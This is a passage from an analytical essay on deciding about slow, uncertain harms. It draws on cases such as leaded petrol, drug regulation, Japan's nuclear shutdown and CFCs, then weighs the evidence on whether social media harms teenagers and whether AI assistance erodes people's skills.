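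Shifting baselines could in principle explain the stable answers too. If standards of politeness had fallen since 1965, people might now call behaviour respectful that their grandparents would have called rude. Measurements of behaviour are less open to this objection. Yuan and colleagues (2022) combined 511 studies in which Americans played games where each player could gain by letting others cooperate. Cooperation rose slightly between 1956 and 2017. Most of the games were played by strangers in laboratories and don't cover all of morality, but the results show no sign of a general collapse.

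People's belief that things are getting worse is therefore very weak evidence that they are. Suppose most people would report a decline 95% of the time if it were real and 84% of the time if it were not. Such a report multiplies the odds of a real decline by 0.95/0.84, or about 1.13, which raises a probability of 20% only to 22%. Silence is also weak evidence that nothing has declined, because young fishers, for example, do not complain about losing fish they have never seen.

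### What starting probability the record supports

A reliable estimate of how often warnings prove right would require a list of suspicions recorded before anyone knew the answers. The International Agency for Research on Cancer keeps something close to this for cancer. Since the early 1970s, its expert panels have assessed about 1,000 chemicals, occupations and other exposures, chosen because people encounter them and there is some reason to suspect them. The panels have judged that about 130, or one in eight, cause cancer in people and that about 95 more "probably" do, for a total of a little over one in five. They could not classify about half.

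A starting probability between 10% and 25% is therefore defensible for a suspected cause of cancer with enough evidence to interest such a panel. This is the probability that it can cause cancer at all, not that it causes serious harm, because the panels do not judge how many cases it causes at the doses people receive. The range does not apply to suspicions that nobody has investigated, which are far more numerous and probably turn out to be right much less often.

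The details of a case should move the figure up or down. Lead was a known poison that accumulates in the body, and workers had already died from the additive when Henderson gave his warning. DES had caused cancer in animals. The radiation from a mobile phone is too weak to break chemical bonds, and researchers have not established any other way it could cause cancer. Someone who looked only at these facts would have thought the warnings about lead and DES much more likely to be right than the one about mobile phones. But it is easy to tell afterwards which facts mattered. Saccharin had also caused cancer in animals, and the warning about it was wrong.

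No comparable list exists for slow declines in people's abilities or behaviour, such as worsening reading. The cancer figures cannot be applied to such declines, because researchers can test a chemical on animals but have no such test for a change in how a whole society reads. The record therefore does not support any particular starting probability that a warning of this kind is right.

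## What waiting costs and what acting too early costs

Without a reliable probability of harm, a decision about a slow decline depends heavily on how bad it would be to wait too long or to act too early. The threshold for acting comes from comparing those two mistakes, and it assumes that a government must make a final decision now. In practice, a government can often postpone the decision until it knows more, which changes the comparison when one of the choices cannot be undone.

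### The value of keeping an option open

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to develop wild land now or later. Building on the land destroys its wild state for good, while leaving it wild keeps both choices open. If people will later learn more about what the land is worth, that flexibility has a value of its own, which economists call option value or quasi-option value.

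Suppose a new product would bring benefits worth 10 in each of two periods. There is a 20% chance that it does harm worth 100, and nobody can stop the harm once people have started using the product. Releasing it at once is worth

10 + 10 − 0.2 × 100 = 0.

On this calculation, releasing the product is no better for a government than banning it forever. But suppose the government can wait for one period while researchers establish for certain whether the product is harmful. People then use it in the second period only if it is safe. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10, or 8. Waiting gives up benefits worth 12 on average but avoids an expected loss of 20.

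If people can stop the harm, the answer changes. Suppose one period of use would reveal it, and withdrawing the product would then limit the loss to 20. Releasing the product at once is now worth

10 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 14.

Waiting would be a mistake, although the chance of harm is still 20%.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a general formula. In a simplified form, option value is

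E[max(*B*, 0)] − max(E[*B*], 0),

where *B* is the net benefit of releasing the product in the second period, 0 is the value of keeping it off the market, and E means the average over the possible outcomes. In the example where nobody can stop the harm, *B* is 10 if the product is safe and −90 if it is harmful. A government that learns the truth before choosing gets 10 or 0, which averages 8. One that has to choose in advance faces an average of −10 from releasing the product, so it keeps the product off the market and gets 0. The option value is therefore 8. It can never be negative, because someone who learns more can always ignore the news and choose as she would have done anyway.

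Precautions can be irreversible too. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* gives the example of climate policy. A government that pays for equipment to cut emissions cannot recover the money if warming turns out to be mild, but if it waits, greenhouse gases accumulate. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to delay both the spending and the emissions, and the choice depends on which would be worse to regret.

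Economists have seldom measured option value in environmental decisions. According to the OECD, Bulte and colleagues (2002) estimated it for tropical forest in Costa Rica and found that it justified some extra conservation. But it mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about value, such as how much the forest benefits people in other countries.

### When only use reveals the harm

Waiting is valuable only if people learn something in the meantime, and with slow, hidden harm they may not. If only long use would reveal the danger, then after a period of waiting the chance of harm is still 20%, and releasing the product for the remaining period is still worth −10. Keeping it off the market is worth 0, so the government does that, and it could keep doing so forever for the same reason.

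Somebody has to use the product for anyone to find out, but not everybody does. Suppose 1% of the population uses it in the first period while researchers watch them closely. The users gain 0.1 in benefits, and if the product is harmful, they suffer harm worth 1. If the researchers are certain to detect the harm by the end of the period, the trial is worth

0.1 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 1 = 7.9.

That is almost as good as learning the truth without exposing anyone.

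| Policy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| **Release to everyone, harm cannot be stopped** | 0 |
| **Release to everyone, harm can be stopped after one period at a loss of 20** | 14 |
| **Wait and learn the truth** | 8 |
| **Wait and learn nothing** | 0 |
| **Trial on 1%, certain to reveal the harm** | 7.9 |
| **Trial on 1%, 90% chance of revealing the harm** | 6.1 |
| **Trial on 1%, 50% chance of revealing the harm** | −0.1 |

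The last row is negative because the government exposes volunteers in a trial too weak to change its decision. If the trial finds no harm, the probability of harm falls only from 20% to 11%, and general release would still lose more than it gained. In this example, a trial needs at least a 56% chance of revealing the harm before finding none can justify release.

A "period" also has to last as long as the harm takes to appear, so the other 99% may have to go without the product for decades. That wait could be unacceptable for a treatment that saves lives, but it would be easy to accept for a slightly better sweetener.

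### When the prospect of learning calls for more caution

Many slow harms, such as those from asbestos or greenhouse gases, grow with total exposure. People can choose how much exposure to accept now, rather than only whether to allow a product. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, show that people should accept less exposure now if they will soon learn how dangerous it is, but only under certain conditions.

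In their model, people consume an amount *c*₁ of a possibly toxic good now and *c*₂ later. The damage comes in the second period and equals

*x*(*δc*₁ + *c*₂),

where *x* is the unknown toxicity and *δ* is the fraction of the earlier consumption that is still toxic. Gollier and colleagues compare two societies that start with the same beliefs about *x*. One expects scientific news between the two periods and the other does not.

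Expecting to learn more about a danger affects how much a society consumes now in two opposite ways. The society will be able to adjust its later consumption to the danger, so it can expect to be better off, which is a reason to worry less and consume more now. But its later exposure will also depend on what it learns, which makes its future more variable. People who save more when the future is uncertain will therefore consume less now.

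The balance depends on *risk aversion*, which measures how much people dislike uncertainty, and *prudence*, which measures how strongly uncertainty makes them save. If *v* is the utility of consumption, absolute risk aversion is −*v*″/*v*′ and absolute prudence is −*v*‴/*v*″. For small risks, or risks with only two outcomes, the prospect of better information later justifies more caution now when prudence is more than twice risk aversion.

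Economists often assume that *v*′(*x*) = *x*^(−*γ*), where *x* is now consumption. Risk aversion is then *γ*/*x* and prudence is (*γ* + 1)/*x*, so the condition becomes *γ* + 1 > 2*γ*, or *γ* < 1. Under this assumption, halving a person's consumption makes an extra pound worth 2^*γ* times as much to her. The prospect of learning is a reason for more caution if that figure is below 2 and for less caution if it is above 2. Gollier and colleagues report that estimates of *γ* range from 0.1 to 100, so even the direction of the effect is unsettled.

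The case for caution is stronger if people cannot remove what has already accumulated. In a simulation with *γ* at 0.5, the prospect of fairly informative news reduced present consumption from 10 to 4, and to less than 2 when people could not reduce the stock faster than it decays. With *γ* at 1, the prospect of news made no difference unless that limit applied. With *γ* at 2, the prospect of news and the limit had opposite effects, and together they could either raise or lower present consumption.

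The prospect of more research is therefore not, on its own, a good argument for either restricting an activity or leaving it alone. In the model, new findings arrive no matter how little people consume. But where researchers can learn only from use, cutting consumption also reduces what they learn, which is another reason to choose a closely watched trial over a general pause.

### Collingridge's dilemma

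The British scholar David Collingridge described a related difficulty in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what effects it will have. By the time they know, so much else depends on it that change is slow and expensive. Leaded petrol, for example, was slow and expensive to replace because manufacturers had designed engines around it for decades.

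In the two-period example, the dilemma concerns *s*, the loss from stopping. If one period of use reveals the harm, releasing the product at once is worth 18 − 0.2*s*, while waiting to learn the truth is worth 8, so immediate release is better as long as *s* is below 50. Suppose people could withdraw the product at a loss of 20 within a year, but researchers take ten years to discover the harm. By then, firms and households have reorganised around the product and the loss is 80, so immediate release is worth only 2. Its value is lower because people come to depend on the product faster than researchers can study it, even though the product is no more likely to be harmful.

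Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem. He recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply. A town that adopts a new way of treating its water, for example, could keep the old plant in working order. If this costs 3 and reduces the loss from switching back from 80 to 20, the new treatment is worth 14 before that cost and 11 after it, which is better than either waiting or committing to it completely.

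This advice suits slow, hidden harm because no one has to identify the harm in advance. Keeping the old plant lets the town stop using the new treatment, but it does not cure people the treatment has already made ill.

### What slower drug approval cost

When a regulator delays a useful product, the people who suffer are hard to identify. For example, nobody can name the patients whom an unavailable drug would have saved. Economists have tried to estimate such losses from the 1962 amendments to American drug law, which required companies to prove that their drugs worked.

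The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate in 1973. American companies introduced about 41 new drugs a year between 1951 and 1962, but only about 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. Peltzman used the earlier relationship between new drugs and the size of the market to predict how many drugs companies would have introduced without the amendments, and he attributed most of the fall to them. He accepted that patients had saved money on ineffective drugs, but calculated that they had lost more from the drugs that weren't introduced. He put the net loss as equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on the $5 billion they spent on drugs each year.

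Critics dispute how much of the decline the law caused, because the decline began before 1962. Beckman, who interviewed executives at eight drug companies, found that the amendments had no observable effect on it between 1963 and 1967. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain, which regulated drugs more lightly. If the American decline would otherwise have matched Britain's, American regulation roughly halved research productivity.

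Counting new drugs also treats the absence of a useless drug as a loss. When the FDA reviewed products it had approved before 1962, it judged about 1,000 of some 3,400 to be ineffective. Peltzman tried to allow for this, partly by checking whether sales of new drugs fell as doctors gained experience with them. That method works only if doctors notice when a drug fails. Doctors kept prescribing DES for almost two decades after a trial found no benefit, so it would have looked like a success if judged by sales.

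The heart drug practolol illustrates both kinds of loss. British doctors began prescribing it in 1970, but the United States never approved it. In 1975 a large trial found that it reduced deaths after heart attacks. By then doctors had discovered that long use could scar the lining of the abdomen and damage the eyes, sometimes causing blindness. The manufacturer withdrew the tablets. American patients escaped these injuries but had to wait until 1981 for the FDA to approve a safer drug of the same type for heart attack survivors.

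In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and use the money to hire more reviewers, which made approval faster. Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that earlier access to drugs saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They estimated that the harm was at most 56,000 years of life lost, based on the drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. Carpenter and colleagues (2008) found that drugs the FDA approved just before its new deadlines were more likely to have serious safety problems later.

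The comparison by Philipson and colleagues is good evidence that faster review did more good than harm, counting only harm that had been noticed. If one of the drugs causes cancer after thirty years, it will be missing from the list of withdrawals.

Mulligan (2022), in *Peltzman Revisited*, adds that while a regulator deliberates, many patients turn to substitutes outside the FDA's control, which may be neither safe nor effective, so any harm from these substitutes counts against delay. He concludes that the accelerated approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits. But delay in a pandemic kills people within weeks, and few products suspected of slow harm have benefits that large and that urgent.

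An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes policymakers' response to several early attempts at such calculations as "exceedingly chilly". One likely reason is that officials get the blame for a drug that injures people but seldom for one that arrives late.

### Deaths after Japan closed its reactors

Sunstein objects that restrictions carry their own risks, and Japan's nuclear shutdown is a well-studied example. Within 14 months of the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, every reactor in the country had stopped. Nuclear power had supplied about 30% of Japan's electricity before the accident. Power companies replaced it mostly with imported fossil fuels and raised their prices by as much as 38% in some regions.

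Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production*, estimated how many deaths the higher electricity prices caused. They used monthly records from 21 large cities between 2007 and 2014. Prices rose at different times and by different amounts, depending largely on how much a region had relied on nuclear power, so the increases did not simply reflect household demand. They then checked whether extreme temperatures killed more people when electricity cost more.

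After the Fukushima nuclear accident, higher electricity prices led Japanese households to use less electricity, which most of them relied on for heating. Neidell and colleagues attribute at least 1,280 additional deaths in very cold weather between 2011 and 2014 to the higher prices. The cities they studied contain 28% of Japan's population. If the rest of the country responded in the same way, the total would be over 4,500. An earlier projection put the eventual deaths from the accident's radiation at 130.

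*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, stated in its abstract that the shutdown had contributed to more deaths than the accident. The published abstract omits this claim, but the comparison remains in the text. This comparison is a poor test of the decision to close the other reactors, because closing them could not save anyone from an accident that had already happened. Deaths from the shutdown should be compared with the deaths it might have prevented in future accidents. The figure of 130 also leaves out deaths from the strain of evacuation. Officials in Fukushima prefecture have attributed more than 2,000 deaths to the indirect effects of the disaster, and evacuation was a major cause.

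Even so, the estimate gives serious reason to doubt that the shutdown was obviously the safe choice. Suppose another accident would have killed 2,500 people and had a 10% chance of happening during those four years. The closures would then have saved 250 lives on average, far fewer than 4,500. A complete case for or against them would also have to include the air pollution from the extra fossil fuels and the land an accident could make uninhabitable.

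*Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) uses a different method and reaches a larger figure, estimating that the Japanese government's campaigns to reduce electricity use caused nearly 7,710 premature deaths a year. The targets varied by region. In 2011 the target was a 15% cut around Tokyo, while Okinawa, which had no nuclear power, had no target. The paper compares how deadly extreme temperatures were under different targets.

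Guojun He and Takanari Tanaka found that saving electricity after the Fukushima accident increased deaths most in hot weather, when the government was encouraging people to use fans or set their air conditioners to 28°C. In the Tokyo and Tohoku areas, the average air-conditioner setting rose from 24.1°C to 26.4°C in the first summer. Neidell and colleagues had found that electricity prices had no such effect on deaths in hot weather. He and Tanaka suggest that the results differ because prices explain only 10% to 30% of the fall in electricity use, while appeals and social pressure explain most of it.

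The two estimates overlap, so adding them together would count some deaths twice. Both depend on statistical comparisons between regions, and one puts the number of deaths per year several times higher than the other. In both, the deaths result from people using less heating or cooling. Much of that harm came from how the government carried out the precaution. It could have closed the reactors while urging elderly people to keep their air conditioners on and subsidising their bills.

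The reactors could be restarted, as the first was in August 2015, but the deaths were permanent. A false alarm can therefore do permanent damage even when the precaution is temporary, so a calculation that treats only missed harm as irreversible will favour precaution too much.

### What late action on the ozone layer would have cost

Acting late also causes harm, which is easy to underestimate when it takes decades to appear. The European Environment Agency's chapter on the costs of inaction gives the ozone layer as an example. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in many refrigerators and aerosol cans, could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet radiation. Skin cancers from the extra radiation peak about 60 years after exposure, so a government that insisted on seeing those cancers before acting would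 still be waiting.

Researchers could learn much sooner by measuring the ozone itself. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which first required them to halve their use of CFCs. They tightened this to a complete phase-out as the evidence grew stronger. Although CFCs were already in everyday use all over the world, phasing them out proved easier than Collingridge's dilemma would suggest.

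The chapter estimates that by 2050 the agreement will prevent about 47,000 skin cancers a year in north-western Europe. Of these, 99.5% would be types that kill about 1% of patients, and the rest would be melanomas, which kill about 24%. The number of deaths avoided each year is therefore

47,000 × (0.995 × 0.01 + 0.005 × 0.24) ≈ 520.

The chapter estimates that the benefit for the region is at least €3 billion a year when other effects of the radiation are included. Damage done before the phase-out will still cause about 14,000 additional cancers.

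These figures depend on a forecast of how much ozone the world would have lost without the agreement, and they do not subtract the cost of replacing CFCs. They also leave out the climate benefit. CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, and over two decades the agreement prevented emissions equivalent to about 215 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, worth €2,150 billion at €10 a tonne. Estimates of the cost of a missed harm can be too low because they include only the damage people have already thought of.

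For a harm this slow, the result also depends on the *discount rate*, the percentage by which economists reduce the value of future costs for each year before they occur. American economists used 10% when they assessed the harm from lead. The British government's Stern review of climate change used about 1.4%. A loss of €1 million in 60 years counts as about €3,300 today at 10% and about €434,000 at 1.4%.

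The chapter argues for almost no discount on future deaths. Economists discount future money mainly because they expect people to be richer, but richer people will also pay more to avoid a risk of death, so the two adjustments roughly cancel out. The remaining discount is 0.1% a year, for the small chance that society will not survive. At that rate, the loss counts as about €942,000 today. Two officials who agree on the probability and size of a slow harm could therefore differ almost three-hundredfold on how much to spend preventing it, because they use different discount rates.

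## Whether social media and AI are causing a slow decline

The dispute over social media and teenagers is about what the evidence shows, who has to supply it, and what the consequences of each kind of mistake would be.

### Teenagers and social media

In May 2023 the US Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, issued an advisory on social media and young people's mental health. Up to 95% of Americans aged 13 to 17 used social media, and Murthy said there was not yet enough evidence to conclude that it was safe enough for them, though he did not claim to have proved it harmful. The advisory cited a study of about 6,600 adolescents in which those who spent more than three hours a day on social media had roughly twice the risk of poor mental health. It also listed benefits, such as support for teenagers who feel isolated.

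Murthy treated safety as the claim that needs proof, as drug law does. But a Surgeon General cannot regulate companies, so the default stayed the same and teenagers kept using the platforms. His critics could reply, just as truthfully, that nobody had shown social media to be unsafe.

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that social media is a major cause of harm to teenagers. He points out that depression and self-harm among teenagers, especially girls, rose sharply in several countries in the early 2010s, just as their social lives moved onto smartphones. He argues that phones displaced sleep and time with friends, and that companies designed the apps to be hard to stop using.

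Haidt also argues that researchers who doubt him are asking for something like proof beyond reasonable doubt, while parents and legislators should use the civil standard and act if harm is more likely than not. He adds that children would lose little by joining social media a few years later, even if he is wrong, whereas the damage from not acting would be very large if he is right.

This argument supports an even lower standard of proof than the one he asks for. If waiting until 16 does a teenager a ninth as much harm as it might prevent, the threshold for acting is a 10% chance of harm, not 50%. But waiting harms some teenagers more than others. A gay teenager in a small town, for example, may lose the only people he can talk to openly. A law also binds families who would have weighed the harms differently, so it needs a better justification than one family's decision does.

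Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, replied to Haidt in *Nature* in 2024. She wrote that hundreds of researchers had looked for the large effects he describes and had found only small associations or none. Studies that followed young people over time often suggested that those already struggling used social media more, or used it differently. She also warned that blaming phones could draw attention away from other causes of distress, such as violence and poverty. In December 2023, a committee of the US National Academies concluded that published research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population.

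### Small averages and conflicting follow-ups

In one of the largest experiments on the subject, Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2025) paid about 35,000 American adults to deactivate Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 election, some for six weeks and others for only one. Compared with the one-week break, the six-week break improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. An improvement of 0.06 would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

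A small average effect can hide serious harm to a few people. If social media lowered the well-being of 5% of its users by a full standard deviation and did nothing to the rest, the average drop would be 0.05 standard deviations. There is some evidence that effects differ between people. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) cites a study of adolescents in which using social media was associated with feeling better for some, feeling worse for others, and little or no change for the rest.

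Experiments of this kind also cannot test Haidt's main hypothesis, which is about groups. A girl who quits Instagram on her own still has friends who spend the evening on it, and she may now feel left out. The imagined trial of 1,000 cars had the same limitation, since it could not show what happens once nearly everyone drives. Luca Braghieri and colleagues (2022) came closer to a test by using the different times at which Facebook reached American colleges between 2004 and 2006. Students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations after Facebook arrived. But these students were young adults using an early version of the site on computers.

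The best recent studies of younger people disagree. Jason Nagata and colleagues (2025) followed nearly 12,000 American children for three years from the age of nine or ten. When children used social media more than their own average, they tended to have more symptoms of depression a year later, but a rise in symptoms did not predict more use. This is evidence against the idea that the two are linked only because unhappy children use social media more. In January 2026, however, researchers at the University of Manchester reported that among about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14, heavier use did not predict more symptoms of anxiety or depression the following year.

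Both teams relied on children's own reports of their use, and neither could control what each child used. A quarrel with friends could lead a child to spend more time online and also make her depressed later. On the present evidence, the average effect on an individual is probably small, but use could still seriously harm a minority, or affect a whole generation in ways that comparisons between individuals would miss.

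### Australia's age limit

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required platforms such as Instagram, TikTok and Snapchat to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts. Companies that fail to do so can be fined up to A$49.5 million. Parliament imposed this restriction while researchers were still arguing about whether social media causes harm. Companies must show that they are trying to keep children under 16 off their platforms, but they do not have to show that their products are safe.

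The early results measure enforcement, not mental health. In January 2026 the government reported that platforms had deactivated or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. That figure counts accounts rather than teenagers, and one teenager can have several accounts or open a new one.

Australia's age limit should be a better test of Haidt's hypothesis than paying individuals to quit, since friends lose their accounts together. But it began across the country on the same day, so researchers can't compare the children it covers with Australians of the same age whom it doesn't. They can compare Australia with New Zealand, but anything else that changed in only one of the countries could mislead them. They can also compare children just below the age limit with those just above it, but the two groups are often friends, so the limit may affect both.

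Partial compliance would make any benefit harder to detect. If the limit kept half of the under-16s off the platforms and leaving improved their well-being by 0.06 standard deviations, the average would rise by only 0.03. The limit has also been in force for less than a year, which is too short to reveal effects that build up through adolescence.

### What people can do when the AI is taken away

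Researchers who study AI have one advantage over those who study social media, which is that they can give an AI tool to some people at random, take it away, and then test what everyone can do without it.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such trials with 1,222 Americans recruited online. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems. Some had an AI assistant that already had the solutions, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on getting answers right.

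The second trial repeated the first with a better design, and the third used reading questions from practice materials for the SAT, an American college admission test. The results on the final three problems were:

| Trial | People analysed | Solved: had AI earlier | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: had AI earlier | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fractions** | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
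| **Fractions, improved design** | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| **Reading** | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could pass that check by copying. The rule removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so more of the weaker participants stayed in the AI group. In the second trial, Liu and colleagues excluded people based on a short test taken before the assistant was available. The gap in correct answers was 6 percentage points, down from 17 in the first trial, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. The evidence that people perform worse alone is therefore stronger than the evidence that they give up sooner.

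The loss was concentrated among the 61% of AI users in the second trial who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. People chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so this difference doesn't show that hints are harmless. Those who reported not using it at all solved 89%, while the group that never had it solved 77%. Neither group had any help from AI, so the non-users were probably better at fractions or more motivated to begin with. The same could be true of those who asked for hints.

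*When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI and human skills, reports a similar pattern in other experiments. In one, nearly 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Unrestricted access raised their practice grades by 48%, but once they lost it, they scored 17% lower in the exam than students who had never had it. In another, 52 software developers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI scored about 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who didn't.

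People in these experiments mostly failed to learn a skill, rather than losing one they already had. Both count as deskilling. To show that students failed to learn, researchers can compare them with others who practised unaided, but they can only show that an experienced worker has lost a skill if they know how good she was before.

### When AI tutoring improves learning

The same technology can also help people learn. In a trial that Riva and colleagues describe, 194 physics students took one lesson in class and another with an AI tutor that made them work through the material actively. They learned more with the tutor, and in less time. In another study, using ordinary generative AI raised undergraduates' scores by 0.27 standard deviations on tests they took without it, and the gain was still there a week later. Students who had asked the AI to explain ideas kept more of the gain than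 those who had asked it to write for them. In the high-school experiment, a version of the tutor that gave hints instead of solutions avoided most of the loss.

*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) also cites a World Bank study in Nigeria as evidence that careful design can support learning over time. Secondary-school pupils attended after-school sessions with an AI tutor and a teacher for six weeks. Their English improved by about 0.23 standard deviations compared with pupils who did not attend. But the other pupils received no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the additional teaching.

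Earlier tools also give some reason for optimism. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which pupils who used calculators improved at arithmetic and problem-solving. But a calculator leaves the pupil to decide what to calculate, and an AI model can decide that too, so these studies are weaker evidence about AI than about tools that do only part of a task.

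Anyone who claims that AI in general does or doesn't make people less capable has to explain these results. The direction of the effect seems to depend on whether people still do the part of the work that teaches them something. How people use AI outside experiments therefore matters a great deal, and a trial of a carefully designed tutor doesn't measure that.

### Specialists who already had the skill

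The best-known evidence that professionals lose skills after they start using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to highlight suspicious growths. In the three months before its introduction, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they used AI for only some patients, and found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 they examined without it. If the fall was real, about 60 more patients in every 1,000 went home with an adenoma that the doctors would previously have found.

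The fall is larger than chance would easily explain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. But the two groups of patients came from different months, and the centres carried out 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, almost twice as many as before, so doctors may have been more tired or hurried.

The results with AI switched on raise a further doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, below the earlier figure of 28.4%, even though such systems usually help. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) cites a randomized trial of 685 patients in which AI raised detection from 40.4% to 54.8%. Since the Polish doctors found fewer adenomas even with AI, part of the decline may have come from a heavier workload or a different mix of patients. Sánchez classes the Polish finding as a signal, meaning that it comes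 from a single study or a design that other causes could distort, and that it needs further research.

Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, ran a longer study but measured less. They spent a year with 42 cancer specialists and administrators at a North American hospital system that had begun using AI to plan radiation treatment. They conducted 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which staff talked through their work. Planning became 15% faster and the plans slightly better.

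After a few months, some staff became uneasy. One planner who used to prepare three or four plans by hand now often stopped at one or two, because the AI's suggestion looked good enough. A senior doctor said, "My intuition is rusting." By the ninth month, at least three planners said they had become slower at working by hand. An administrator who heard such concerns asked what the problem was if everything looked good.

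The study by Ehsan and colleagues cannot fully establish whether the specialists lost skill, because it did not test anyone's unaided skill before the AI arrived. The only direct check was an informal exercise in which "a couple" of planners made a plan without AI and took longer than they used to. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers held workshops about the problem they were studying, which may have encouraged people to notice it. Denton and colleagues cite the study as evidence that expertise gradually eroded, but it is better evidence that staff changed how they worked and believed they were losing skill. People often perceive decline where there is none, but these specialists described particular changes in their own work, and the researchers saw some of those changes happen.

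The study does describe a plausible mechanism. Planners make fewer plans by hand, so they get less practice, and the hospital does not notice because it measures only the finished plans. The study also suggests that a hospital could easily check for an early sign of this by counting how many plans each planner tries before accepting one.

Longer experience with AI does not always leave people worse off. Riva and colleagues report that customer-support workers who had used an AI assistant kept part of their extra productivity when the system went down. In a three-month experiment with 133 patent lawyers, AI improved junior lawyers' drafts the most. On a later task without AI, mainly the senior lawyers benefited from having used it, while the juniors on average did no better or worse. Anyone who judged the juniors' progress by their assisted work would have greatly overestimated it.

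### From a ten-minute session to years of use

None of these studies can show whether AI causes a slow decline, mainly because they are too short. Liu and colleagues tested people minutes after removing the assistant and say they do not know whether the effect lasts even a few hours. The loss cannot keep growing at the same rate. If each session reduced the share of problems people could solve by another six percentage points, someone who began at 77% would be unable to solve any after 13 sessions. The loss might fade overnight, level off, or build up much more slowly, and testing people after a single session cannot show which.

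Reviews of the research describe the same lack of long-term evidence. Riva and colleagues write that the evidence mostly covers "minutes to weeks". *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) collected 584 studies, only 21 of them about AI. Most of the AI studies tested or questioned people once and relied heavily on self-reports. The review was designed to find harm and left out benefits, yet it found little research that followed people over time.

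Self-reports cannot fill this gap. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) describes a survey that office workers answered twice. Those who depended more on AI also reported losing more skill, but nobody tested whether they had. People may lose skill without realising it, or worry about AI and report a loss that has not happened.

Existing records can cover longer periods. *PAUSE* (2026) describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a teaching program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on problems that AI could easily solve, and they later did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered. This is closer to evidence of a lasting effect than a ten-minute experiment. But ChatGPT arrived while schools were still recovering from the pandemic, so a change over time alone is not enough to establish that AI was the cause.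 The strongest comparison would be with problems that AI could not easily solve, because the pandemic should have affected both kinds.

Some claims of long-term decline rest on very little measurement. Eliav (2026), in *The Cognitive Divergence*, estimates that the amount of text people can take in at a sitting fell from about 16,000 tokens (short pieces of words) in 2004 to 1,800 in 2026. The figure comes from multiplying the time people spend reading a document, a fixed reading speed of 5.28 tokens a second, and a factor for how well they understand it:

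- 2004: 1,515 × 5.28 × 2.0 ≈ 16,000
- 2026: 284 × 5.28 × 1.2 ≈ 1,800

Reading speed is the same in both years, so the whole decline comes from the other two numbers, which Eliav estimated. In the measurements behind the paper, the time office workers looked at one screen before switching fell from about 150 seconds in 2004 to 47 seconds in 2016, then stayed level until the data ended in 2020. Eliav found that changing the estimates by 30% did not reverse the result, as expected given that he had assumed a fivefold fall in reading time. The calculation shows what would follow if people had stopped reading at length, but it isn't evidence that they have.

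It also matters which ability is supposed to be declining. *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review according to which relying on AI can erode particular learned skills, while basic mental abilities are probably more resilient. A planner could become slower at designing radiation treatment while her memory and reasoning stay the same. Evidence that people lose practised skills is therefore weak support for the claim that AI makes them less intelligent.

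Few AI researchers have looked for such losses. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025. Ten covered threats to users' thinking or mental health, and none covered deskilling. Many relevant studies appear in psychology and medical journals instead, but the count suggests that the people who build AI systems seldom check for this harm. The lack of long-term evidence is therefore little reason to think these systems are safe.

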